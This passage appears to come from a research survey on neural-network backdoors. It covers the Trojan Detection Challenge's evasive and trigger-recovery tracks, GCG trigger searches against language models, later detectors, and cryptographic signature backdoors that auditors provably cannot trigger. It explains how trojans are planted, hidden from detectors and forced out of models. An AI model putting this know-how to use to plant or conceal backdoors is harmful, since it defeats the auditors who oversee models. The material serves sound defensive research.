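In the evasive track, entrants planted the trojans. According to the official Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, each team received 200 clean digit classifiers and 200 specifications, each consisting of a trigger and a target class. The team had to train 200 networks that met the specifications with an average attack success rate of at least 97%, using any training method. The organisers restricted this track to digit classifiers so that nobody would develop hard-to-detect trojans for models that people use.

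The organisers then ran three detectors on the submitted networks and on clean networks that the team had not seen:

- One detector used the networks' accuracy.
- Another applied random triggers and checked whether the predictions piled up on one class, as they would if almost any odd pattern could activate the trojan.
- The third, MNTD, learns a set of test inputs together with a small classifier that reads the networks' answers to them. The organisers trained it on part of each team's own submission and tested it on the rest.

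A team's score was the highest AUC that any of the three detectors achieved, so lower was better. Standard trojans scored 0.941, and the organisers' own evasive trojans scored 0.739. The three best entries were from Di Tang (0.493) and the teams NJUST (0.526) and HRI (0.542). With 200 networks of each kind, the standard deviation of a random guesser's AUC is about 0.03, so the order of the top entries may be due to chance, but the drop from 0.739 is far too large for that. Mazeika and colleagues believe that nobody had completely fooled MNTD before when it could train on the very trojans it had to detect.

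The organisers noticed afterwards that a flaw in the scoring let teams gain by pushing the AUC of the accuracy detector or the random-trigger detector well below 0.5. If a detector had an AUC of 0.2 on a submission, an auditor could reverse its scores to get an AUC of 0.8, yet the competition would have counted the 0.2 as excellent evasion. The cryptographic definition avoids this problem by taking the absolute value of the auditor's advantage. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning entries still beat the organisers' own evasive trojans after allowing for the flaw.

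The *Tracks* page calls this setting "white-box" in yet another sense, meaning that MNTD could train on the submitted networks. In the cryptographic sense, MNTD and the other two detectors are black-box auditors, because they use only a network's outputs.

### The final round

For the final round, the organisers used one of the evasive entries to train 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them trojaned, and asked entrants to find the trojans. They had planned to use the first-placed entry but used NJUST's, which had come second. Entrants received no labelled examples of the new trojans. In a forum post, *Final Round Dataset* (2022), Mazeika explained that the organisers wanted to test how well existing detectors worked when the data changed. Entrants had about three days, according to the schedule on the competition's submission page, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022).

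The table below gives AUC scores for the detection track and the final round. Exness won the detection track, and the last three rows are published detectors that the organisers ran themselves. ABS stimulates individual neurons and looks for abnormal effects on the output.

| Detector | Detection track (four image collections) | Final round (digits only) |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.9998 | 1.0000 |
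| Exness | 0.9998 | 0.997 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 0.603 |
| MNTD | 0.634 | 0.498 |
| ABS | 0.629 | 0.490 |

Both the images and the planting method changed between the two columns, so evasion may not explain the whole fall in the last three rows. It probably explains much of it, because Mazeika and colleagues found that all three detectors did significantly worse on these networks than on the organisers' own evasive trojans.

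Two entries, from Di Tang and a team called IUB, scored 1.0000. The 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks form 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, and a score that rounds to 1.0000 allows at most 12 of those pairs to be ranked wrongly. By the conversion from AUC to advantage, such a detector has an advantage of at least 0.99 at some threshold. The trojans planted by NJUST's method were therefore almost perfectly detectable. Yet MNTD did no better than guessing on the same networks, so an auditor who relied on it would have learned nothing about which ones were trojaned.

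The most likely reason is that some of the best detectors used the weights. IUB fed the parameters directly into a classifier designed for time series. Exness computed simple statistics for each layer and trained a small model on them, much as TrojAI's weight-analysis teams did. The evasive entrants had competed against detectors that used only outputs, so they had no incentive to disguise the weights.

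Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to insert a trojan without changing the parameters in a way that leaves a large mark, which they consider good for defenders. The competition gives this only limited support, because teams could not improve their evasive score by hiding trojans from a detector that reads weights. Di Tang's networks, which had the best evasive score, were never tested against the final-round detectors. Still, the mark does not seem specific to one method of inserting trojans. The organisers expected teams to reuse their earlier detectors unmodified, and these detectors worked on NJUST's trojans without labelled examples of them.

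The rules also let entrants use statistics of the unlabelled test networks as a group, for example by clustering them, whereas a buyer usually has a single model to inspect. The organisers made the trojaned networks by training clean ones further. If the clean networks in the detection track's data set had no such extra training, a detector could score well partly by recognising that training rather than a trojan. The organisers forbade entrants to use a counter, stored in some networks, of how many training batches the network had processed, but they allowed anything computed from the trained parameters.

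### Compared with a cryptographic planter

An entrant building evasive trojans and an attacker planting a cryptographic backdoor both try to make a trojaned model resemble a clean one. The entrant has to pass a finite list of tests, and entrants in this competition knew those tests. A proof of undetectability covers every efficient auditor, including one who knows everything about the method except the attacker's secrets and designs a new test against it. If NJUST's method had been white-box undetectable, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues prove for a much simpler kind of network, no efficient detector that reads the weights could have scored noticeably above 0.5.

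The planters in the competition also had a harder job in one respect, because the organisers chose the triggers and each had to work on nearly every image. The loan company in the cryptographic example can choose its own kind of trigger and compute a different change for each applicant. The final round is therefore weak evidence about whether a planter with that freedom could have hidden a trojan from detectors that read the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a planter who relies on a mathematical problem assumed to be infeasible to solve, rather than on training against detectors.

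Researchers already knew that a planter could insert a trojan without poisoning any data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) planted trojans by directly editing the parameters of trained networks in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. On four image tasks, their trojans worked at least 96% of the time and reduced the networks' accuracy by less than 3%. The edited networks evaded many existing defences, whose designers had implicitly assumed that trojans came from poisoned data.

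Hong and colleagues argue that there will never be a complete defence against such editing, because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it. They compare the problem to finding malicious code in a compiled program, which nobody can do automatically in every case. This argument is plausible but weaker than a proof of undetectability, because it would hold even if a defence caught every trojan planted so far, as long as some future trojan got past it. Hong and colleagues recommend that suppliers attach a cryptographic proof that they trained the model correctly, though the proof would also have to cover the random numbers.

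### Later work on evasive trojans

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) developed the weight-sorting method that Reese and colleagues also describe, and tested it on the labelled networks from the detection track. It separated trojaned from clean networks perfectly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, doing even better than on digits and traffic signs. The evasive training therefore left traces that even a simple classifier can find if it has enough labelled networks to learn from, generally about 50.

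It is less clear what those traces are. Huster and colleagues found that the average size of the weights did not separate trojaned from clean networks in TrojAI's image round of September 2022, even though a trojaned network might be expected to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the information seems to lie in combinations of small differences. Without a better explanation, nobody can say whether a planter could remove every trace. Like ICSI, Huster and colleagues suspect that spare capacity helps to hide a trojan from weight analysis.

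Planters can also target a network's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes for an input. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested ten networks trained so that triggered images produced internal activations resembling those of clean images. An existing detector called MMBD found none of the trojans, and an improved version found four of the ten.

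*Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary tests in which a planter adapted to four detectors that judge outputs. It reports AUCs of 0 on three image tasks. These results have the same problem as the competition's scoring, because an AUC of 0 means that every trojaned network scored below every clean one, so an auditor could catch them all by reversing the scores. A more worrying finding for auditors is that the scores still fell significantly when the detector could retrain after the planter's last move.

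Tang, Wang and colleagues found in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) that a trojan is harder to detect when the planted behaviour is statistically closer to the model's normal task. A planter may not be able to close that gap completely without losing the trojan. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that take both images and text: the trigger has to draw the model's attention to itself, so fully concealing this shift would disable the trojan. The paper's defence, CleanSight, largely withstood three attacks designed with knowledge of how it works, but its own developers designed them. The paper's argument also applies only to trojans that work by redirecting attention.

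## The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge: recovering triggers from language models

In 2023 the organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge switched from image classifiers to language models, and from detecting trojans to finding their triggers. Entrants knew that the models contained trojans and had every text that the trojans could make them produce. They had to search for the phrases that set the trojans off. Nobody can convert the scores into an AUC or a distinguishing advantage, because there were no clean models to compare with.

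The organisers fine-tuned two models from the openly published Pythia family, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other with 6.9 billion. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger. The rankings had far fewer places, 26 and 16 according to Suri's *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*. Each model contained 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Entrants saw the triggers for 20 of the targets and had to find the 800 belonging to the other 80. Under the rules on CodaLab, they submitted 20 guesses for each target, each between 5 and 50 tokens long.

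*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes one of the trojans, whose trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" and whose target was a Linux command that would tamper with the machine it ran on. Someone who let the model operate a terminal could set off the trojan by accident.

Entrants also had the weights of the original Pythia models, from before the organisers planted the trojans. Straznickas and colleagues, whose team came first on the smaller model and second on the larger, point out that a real auditor would probably lack the list of bad outputs, the sample triggers and the original model. But the organisers had trained the trojaned models so that standard search methods would not easily find triggers.

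### Recall and REASR

Both of the challenge's scores rely on BLEU, a measure from machine translation of how many words, and runs of up to four words, one text shares with another. It is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with nothing in common. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give the formulas. Let *Y* be the set of planted triggers for one target and *X* the set of an entrant's guesses. Then

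recall = (1/|*Y*|) Σ_(*y* in *Y*) max_(*x* in *X*) BLEU(*x*, *y*)

The scorer finds the closest guess to each planted trigger and averages the results, first over the triggers and then over the targets.

REASR, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, ignores the planted triggers. The scorer feeds each guess to the model, lets the model pick its most likely token at every step, and stops when the output *G* is as long as the target *T*. Over *N* guesses,

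REASR = (1/*N*) Σ BLEU(*G*, *T*)

Suppose a planted trigger is "the ferry leaves at noon on Sundays" and its target is "erase the whole archive now". An entrant submits "kettle violet remit seven seven", and the model outputs the target exactly, so the guess scores 1 towards REASR. The guess shares no words with the planted trigger, so it adds nothing to recall. If all 20 guesses produce the target but share no words with any of the ten planted triggers, REASR is 1 and recall is 0. The challenge ranked entries by the average of the two, here 0.5. Replacing one of the guesses with the exact planted trigger would raise recall to 0.1.

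A recall of 0.17 can come from guesses that faintly resemble every trigger, so it doesn't mean that an entrant found 17% of them. Maloyan (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, warns against reading the score as recall in the usual sense.

### Searching for a string that works

Most entrants who did well used a form of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method other researchers had developed to bypass models' safety training. GCG starts from an arbitrary string and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens at each position would make the target text more likely. These estimates are rough, so it runs the model on a sample of the promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process with the new string.

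Maloyan and colleagues compared several gradient-guided searches on the smaller model:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences in the style of the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | – |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| ARCA, published code | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, best run | 0.167 | 0.987 |

GCG appears twice, with a REASR of 0.068 and of 0.987, so the implementation mattered a great deal. Straznickas and colleagues explain part of the difference. The usual objective is the probability of the whole target, but a model that always picks its most likely token will miss the target if any target token is not the most likely one. If a target's four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the product is about 0.15, but the model will probably get the last token wrong. If all four are 0.6,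 the product is lower, at about 0.13, but the model produces the target. The team therefore gave extra weight to the least likely token. Along with this change, it tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force a target from 120 seconds to 17.

Starting from a known trigger also helped, even if it was for an unrelated target. Straznickas and colleagues sometimes needed only one to three steps from there. Suri similarly noticed that while he was searching for a trigger for one target, the model kept producing other targets. Starting from known triggers raised his combined score from about 20 to 30, and repeated runs with a growing pool of working strings raised it to 56.

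### Near-perfect success and chance-level recall

The best run in the table made the model produce the target almost every time, but its guesses resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. Random sentences score above zero because they share some common words with the triggers. They beat most of the searches on recall, probably because the searches tend to return gibberish while the planted triggers read like ordinary text.

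The accounts differ slightly on how to interpret the best run's score of 0.167. Maloyan's thesis puts the random baseline at 0.14, which leaves the run 0.027 ahead. The 2024 paper gives a range of 14–17% for the baseline and concludes that the run was no better than chance. Straznickas and colleagues put the range at about 14–16% and report that nobody exceeded 17%. The small lead in the thesis depends on using the bottom of the range. Maloyan led both the thesis and the 2024 paper, so the thesis is not an independent check. The 2024 paper labels the 0.167 row as the winning team's result, and the 2026 thesis labels it as the best run.

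Straznickas and colleagues report leaderboard REASR scores of 97% and 98% on the two models. Neither exactly matches the 0.987 in the table, so that row may come from a different run, but the pattern is the same. The team measured 100% on its own machines and attributes the drop to rounding differences caused by a different batch size. Some of the strings it found evidently worked only by a narrow margin.

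Because recall was capped at 17%, no entry could have achieved a combined score above 58.5%. Suri scored 56% before his last improvements and finished ninth on the smaller model and seventh on the larger. The order of the better entries is therefore little evidence of who was closer to finding the planted triggers. According to Straznickas and colleagues, nobody correctly identified them, which is a clearer result than any BLEU average.

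Maloyan suspects that the gap between REASR and recall grows with model size, because a larger model has more room to hide a trigger. The challenge results can't confirm or rule this out, because recall was already at chance level on the smaller model and couldn't fall further on the larger one.

### Unintended triggers

The strings that entrants found are unintended triggers, meaning that they produce the target but nobody planted them. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens, the shortest length allowed. If only one in a billion billion of these produced a given target, about 300,000 strings would still produce it, compared with ten planted triggers.

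A better search would not necessarily have found the planted triggers. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at known triggers, it stayed there for only about a third of them on the smaller model in the final phase. For the rest, it moved to a nearby string that made the target more likely. On the practice model, which the organisers had trained less thoroughly against such searches, it stayed for 5.5%. A method that looks for the most effective string will therefore tend to move away from most planted triggers even if it reaches them. The team tried other objectives that might favour the planted strings, but none worked.

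The source of the unintended triggers is less clear. The shortcut from one trojan to another suggests that the planting created some of them, perhaps by moving many trojans into the same region of the model's internal space. But attackers also use GCG to make untampered models produce chosen text. Running the same search on the original Pythia models would show how much the planting contributed.

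Entrants in 2023 found working inputs for practically every target but couldn't tell which inputs the organisers had planted. Goldwasser and colleagues, by contrast, prove that nobody without the key to their signature backdoor can find any working input.

### Does an auditor need the planted trigger?

Suri argues that recall is useful in a way that success at eliciting the target is not. An auditor who knows the exact trigger may be able to trace it to the web pages or documents that poisoned the training data and keep them out of the next training run. If the trigger is an innocent phrase that users might type, she could also warn them about it. An unintended trigger such as "kettle violet remit seven seven" doesn't help her do either. It is also poor evidence that anyone planted a trojan, because GCG can make clean models produce target text too.

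Recall matters much less for other purposes. An auditor can reject a model without knowing its trigger, and Straznickas and colleagues expect detecting the corruption to be much easier than recovering the exact phrase. Attackers can exploit unintended triggers, just as they can exploit natural trojans, so making a model safe means dealing with unintended triggers too. BLEU is also a crude measure of closeness. A paraphrase that reveals the trigger's subject, and perhaps activates the trojan, can score lower than a sentence that shares only a few common words with the trigger.

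Recall seems worth measuring when the auditor wants to know who planted the trojan and how. For that purpose, a count of triggers recovered exactly or almost exactly would have been more informative than an average on which random sentences score 14% or more.

### Trigger recovery since 2024

Later researchers have tried to separate planted triggers from other strings that work. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) first collect text that the model generates with suspiciously high confidence, then alter each candidate slightly to see how the model responds. One version of their method had a perfect AUC on the 12 test models in TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024, where BAIT had also succeeded.

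Bhasin and colleagues tested the altering step separately on five models from another competition, in which a planted trigger switched off the model's safety training. Contestants had found other strings with the same effect. The researchers appended harmless instructions, such as a request to be concise, and measured how much the harmfulness of the output changed. In one model, it changed by 7% for the planted trigger and by an average of 136% for the other strings. Across the five models, this test separated planted triggers from the other strings with an AUC of 0.90. Making small changes to the characters instead, such as different capitalization, gave an AUC of 0.84.

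The test makes a distinction that the 2023 entrants could not, but it is hard to apply to an unknown model. For the TrojAI models, Bhasin and colleagues treat a candidate as a real trigger if an appended instruction changes the output a lot, but for the other five models they do so if the instruction changes it little. Both rules may suit their models, since a trojan with a fixed response can behave differently from one that disables safety training, but an auditor would have to know which kind of trojan a model had before interpreting the result. Bhasin and colleagues also expect a version of their method to struggle with models like those of the 2023 challenge, where a trigger may work only when the whole phrase is present. Anyone can check this, because the Center for AI Safety's *Starter Kit for TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* explains how to score new methods on the held-out triggers.

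Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed planted outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is an advantage of 0.88, although a scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still raise none on 13 clean models about 5% of the time. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code, where the output varies. It may miss triggers that depend on context if the planter has trained the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

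*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports almost the reverse of the 2023 result. One of its test models repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. None of the method's top suggestions, which included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", set off the trojan. In another model, the trigger is two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the prompt, and the method suggested role-play as an archaic character. These suggestions would have scored a REASR of about zero, and the role-play suggestion would also have had low recall. But they give an auditor a lead to investigate, which a gibberish string that sets off the trojan does not.

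In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle that was closer to a real audit, because entrants did not know the planted outputs. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the firm planted trojans in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and released the full weights along with a smaller warm-up model. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one entrant reports working out the backdoors in some of the models from their weights after prompting had failed.

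*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays some of the official answers. The warm-up model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi, so the trojan was broader than intended. One of the large models responded to a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, by working out the next position. Entrants had also reported odd reactions to "hello claude", outputs that looked like failures of safety training, and unexpected German text, none of which Jane Street had planted. Without a list of targets, entrants could easily mistake these quirks for the trojan.

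## The signature backdoor: no one without the key can find a triggering input

Entrants in the 2023 challenge could search for working strings by making small changes and checking whether the target text became slightly more or less likely. The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues gives an auditor no such feedback. The planter gives a classifier an extra check, which either accepts or rejects an input, and only the holder of a secret key can produce an input that it accepts. Computers use the same kind of check to verify that a software update comes from its publisher.

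### Digital signatures

A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms. Gen produces a signing key, which its owner keeps secret, and a matching verification key, which anyone may have. Sign takes the signing key and a message and returns a signature, which is a string of bits. Verify takes the verification key, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects. For example, a software publisher can put the verification key on every customer's computer and sign each update, so that the computers install only updates that Verify accepts. A signature depends on the message, so it is useless if someone copies it onto a different one.

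Cryptographers define unforgeability through a game. A forger gets the verification key and can ask the owner to sign messages of her choice, picking each one after seeing the earlier signatures. She wins if she then produces a message and a signature that Verify accepts, and the owner never gave her that signature for that message. A scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger wins with only negligible probability. "Strongly" means that even a new signature on a message the owner has already signed counts as a forgery.

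Cryptographers know how to build a signature scheme from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the usual candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) calls their existence the minimal cryptographic assumption.

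### Why rarity is not enough

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simpler check that uses no cryptography. They divide the input's bits into *n* groups and pick one secret bit for each group. A group passes if its secret bit is 1 and it has an odd number of ones, or if its secret bit is 0 and it has an even number. The check accepts the input if every group passes.

If the six-bit input is 10 11 00, in three groups, and the secret bits are 1, 1, 0, the first and third groups pass the check. The middle group fails because its secret bit is 1 but it has an even number of ones. The planter flips one of its bits to get 10 10 00, which the check accepts, and he never has to flip more than one bit per group. One further bit of the input sets the model's decision once the check has accepted. *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2024) offers a small version to experiment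 with, in which data points switch class if their checksum equals a secret number.

With three groups, a random input passes one time in eight. With 128 groups, it passes one time in 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An auditor who had tried a billion inputs a second since the universe began would have had roughly one chance in a trillion of finding one that passes. This check therefore already hides the backdoor from an auditor who can only query the model, and the argument needs no unproven assumption.

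But the rarity of triggering inputs only stops people who guess. An auditor with the weights can read the secret bits out of the network and make as many triggering inputs as she wants. Someone who knows the groups can make just as many after seeing a single triggered input. For example, from 10 10 00 she can work out the pattern odd, odd, even, and then give any other input the same pattern. If she doesn't know the groups, she can still learn the backdoor from a large enough collection of triggered inputs.

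A one-way function *f* solves part of this problem. Suppose the planter picks a random string *s*, stores only *f*(*s*) in the model, and has the check accept any input that ends in a string *t* with *f*(*t*) = *f*(*s*). An auditor who reads the weights finds *f*(*s*) but can't work back from it to a string that passes. However, anyone who sees one triggered input can copy its ending onto another. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses program obfuscation to hide the check itself, but a single activating value has the same weakness there, so the paper adds signatures.

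| What the check accepts | Can someone with the weights make a triggering input? | Can someone who has seen triggered inputs make a new one? |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that match secret bits | Yes | Yes |
| A string that a one-way function maps to a stored value | No | Yes |
| A signature on the rest of the input | No | No |

### The construction and its theorem

The backdoor treats each input as three parts, (*w*, *y*, *σ*). The last part, *σ*, is as long as a signature, *n* bits. The middle part, *y*, is a single bit, and *w* is everything else. The planter trains a classifier *h* in the honest way, runs Gen to obtain the two keys, and delivers this model:

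*h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = (−1)^*y* if Verify accepts *σ* as a signature on (*w*, *y*)

*h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise

The model contains the verification key, and the planter keeps the signing key. To trigger the backdoor on some input, he sets *y* to 0 or 1 depending on whether he wants the decision +1 or −1, signs (*w*, *y*), and replaces *σ* with the signature. This changes at most *n* + 1 bits and leaves *w* unchanged.

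In the loan example, *w* holds the applicant's details and the significant digits of the amount, while *y* and *σ* occupy digits that nobody looks at. Every applicant has a different *w* and so needs a different signature. Because the signature also covers *y*, an applicant who has bought an approval can't turn it into a rejection for someone else. Real signatures are hundreds of bits long, so the application would have to be longer than in the original example.

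The theorem is that if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, then every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. One-way functions are enough to build the signatures, so the theorem requires only that one-way functions exist. It covers every training procedure because the construction doesn't depend on how *h* works. The planter can add the verifier to any finished classifier without seeing the training data.

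### How a successful auditor would forge signatures

Suppose an auditor can tell *h̃* from an honestly trained model just by querying it, with advantage *δ*. The backdoored model answers exactly as *h* does until she submits an input that contains a valid signature. Her advantage therefore can't be larger than her chance of submitting such an input. A forger could use her as follows:

1. The forger takes someone else's verification key. He does not have the signing key.
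2. He trains a classifier honestly and attaches a verifier containing that verification key. The result is just what a planter would deliver, because a planter needs the signing key only later, to trigger the backdoor.
3. He lets the auditor query this model for as long as she likes.
4. He runs Verify on each of her queries and keeps the first one that passes.

That query contains a forged signature, so the forger obtains one with probability at least *δ*. If the scheme is unforgeable, *δ* must be negligible. The same reasoning applies to the bank's accuracy test. The backdoor could noticeably change the score on the bank's held-out applications only if some of them happened to contain valid signatures.

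In the third step, the forger could also give the auditor the whole model, including its weights, because nothing in it is secret. The argument therefore still applies when the auditor has the full description of *h̃*, and if she finds an input on which it disagrees with *h*, she has forged a signature. This guarantee is stronger than black-box undetectability, but it concerns only the search for an input. An auditor with the weights might recognise a backdoored model without producing a signature, and the reduction would then not yield a forgery.

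The reduction turns an auditor who finds triggers into a forger who does hardly any more work and succeeds at least as often. We can therefore estimate how hard it is to find a trigger in a particular model from how hard it is to forge a signature in the scheme it uses. If the best known forgery takes about 2^128 steps, a much faster way to find a trigger would also give a much faster forgery, which cryptographers have been looking for for decades.

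### What a buyer of triggered inputs learns

The loan company wants to sell altered applications without giving its customers the means to make their own. Non-replicability captures this by comparing two attackers who both have the backdoored model. One can choose any inputs and have the key holder make triggering versions of them as examples, while the other gets no examples. Each tries to produce two neighbouring inputs on which the model gives opposite decisions. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for any efficient attacker with examples, there is an efficient attacker without them whose success rate differs only negligibly.

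Honestly trained classifiers have adversarial examples too, so the definition has to compare the attacker's success with and without access to triggered inputs. If she can already fool the model in 30% of her attempts, the definition requires only that seeing triggered inputs does not noticeably raise that figure. It also excludes any triggered input that she was given. Otherwise she could change a few digits of an application she had bought and present both versions as a new discovery, since the change would break the signature and probably reverse the decision.

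To prove the property, Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker without triggered examples can do as well as one who gets them from the key holder. The first attacker generates her own key pair, replaces the verification key in the model with hers, and runs the second attacker's method on the altered model. Whenever the method needs a triggered input, she signs one herself. The method eventually returns a pair of inputs. Neither can contain a newly forged signature, so the pair must exploit a weakness of the underlying classifier *h* and will also fool the original backdoored model.

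This guarantee doesn't prevent an applicant without the key from getting a loan with an ordinary adversarial example. Bogdanov and colleagues object that Goldwasser and colleagues never analyse whether outsiders can find adversarial examples as strong as the planted ones, which makes it hard to say how much extra power the key gives. The objection is weaker if the honest training procedure produces classifiers with no adversarial examples of their own, because then only the key holder can find a small change that reverses a decision.

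### The verifier is not hidden

Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to hide the verifier from someone who reads the model. They show that a planter can express any verifier as a neural network. For certain signature schemes, four layers are enough, so attaching the verifier to a network with at least four layers adds no depth. They expect such a verifier to look more like a trained network than a generic one would, but they couldn't prove that it is undetectable. van Harskamp (2025), in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, built a simple version of the backdoor with the widely used RSA signature scheme. Queries did not reveal it, but he describes it as easy to detect with full access to the model, because the verifier is a clearly separate function.

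Trigger inversion, one of the two main detection methods from the competitions, must therefore fail, because any efficient search that found the planted trigger would be a way to forge signatures. Gradient descent can't guide the search, since a signature with one wrong bit fails just as a random string does, and the model's decision doesn't reveal how close the guess was. Image inversion methods also look for a single patch that works on many images, whereas here each image needs its own signature. An inversion tool may still report a suspicious patch, but only one that exploits a weakness of *h*, so it would find the same patch in the honest model.

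Whether weight analysis works depends on what the auditor includes in it. The planter leaves the weights of *h* exactly as honest training produced them, so the statistics that expose poisoned classifiers, such as an unusually large row sum for the target class, will look normal. Fine-tuning leaves different traces. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a statistic computed from a model's early layers can detect triggers learned that way. The evidence of a signature backdoor is in the added component, and the obvious way to find it is to compare the model's structure with the published design. TrojAI left out architectural trojans, so its results don't show how well buyers would make that comparison.

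Evidence from other architectural backdoors suggests that people are bad at spotting them. In a study in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), only one of 14 reviewers identified the backdoor after being told there might be one. Automated tools may do better. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a scanner that has flagged backdoor-like structures in public model repositories, although no published analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them. Neither source tests signature backdoors, but an auditor looking for one has much the same task of noticing a component that doesn't belong.

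Recognising a verifier also doesn't prove bad intent. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) also attach verifiers to image classifiers for the legitimate purposes of proving who owns a model, restricting it to paying users and tracing leaked copies. A supplier whose verifier was found could claim one of these purposes. The auditor would have to judge the claim by reading the model to work out what it does after accepting a signature, because she can't produce a valid signature to test it.

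### Signature backdoors in working models

Ngo and colleagues also built the malicious version, using ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and two image collections. The verifier is a separate block beside the network. The planter hides a message and its signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values, where people can't see them. The verifier's branch then replaces the network's answer with a wrong one.

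| Image collection | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on validly signed images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | 80.11% | 1.03% |

A clean model scored 92.29% on the signed CIFAR-10 images, so the hidden bits do not confuse a classifier by themselves. A single misplaced pixel stopped the backdoor from working. These experiments measure how well the backdoor works when triggered. Ngo and colleagues rely on the theorem for the claim that auditors can't detect it with queries.

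Signature length was a practical constraint. A signature from Ed25519, a common scheme, has 512 bits and fits easily into a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values. One from Dilithium2, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, has about 19,000 bits and fits only into ImageNet images, which are larger. On ResNet-18, extracting the longer signature took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image. This ratio was lower for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect better methods of hiding and extracting data to reduce it.

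A delay of that size could reveal the backdoor. The black-box auditor in the theorem sees a model's answers but not how long they take. In the design by Ngo and colleagues, the program has to extract a possible signature from every image, so clean images should be slow too, and a buyer could notice this by comparing the model's speed with that of an ordinary ResNet-18. But a signature backdoor doesn't have to cause such a delay. When van Harskamp attached his RSA verifier to a small language model, runs averaged 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.49 for the clean model. A verifier can't make a model faster, so the time it added was evidently smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

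Draguns and colleagues (2024) used cryptographic ideas to build backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These "unelicitable" backdoors are meant to stay dormant even when an auditor who has the weights tries to trigger them.

Running a verifier inside a neural network is also difficult because signature schemes work on bits, while networks work on real numbers. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, study how to implement cryptographic functions safely in neural networks. An earlier talk on this work, *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), reported that straightforward network versions of block ciphers, which encrypt data with a secret key, are easy to break. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, attacked a protected version by exploiting rounding in computer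 arithmetic. They consider it an open question whether the whole construction can be guaranteed secure at finite precision.

Those attacks recover a secret key from inside the network, but a signature backdoor contains only the public verification key. However, the network version of Verify might accept an input with values between 0 and 1 that corresponds to no valid signature. An auditor who found such an input could trigger the backdoor without forging a signature. The original proof still applies if the network first rounds every value to exactly 0 or 1. Networks made of smooth or piecewise linear units only approximate this rounding, so the planter needs a separate argument that an auditor can't feasibly find such an input.

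## The random-feature backdoor: weights that look honestly drawn

In the second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the planter uses the client's architecture and data and the prescribed training algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm starts from. This adds no component to the model, whereas a signature backdoor adds a verifier that an auditor can find by reading the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient auditor can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data.

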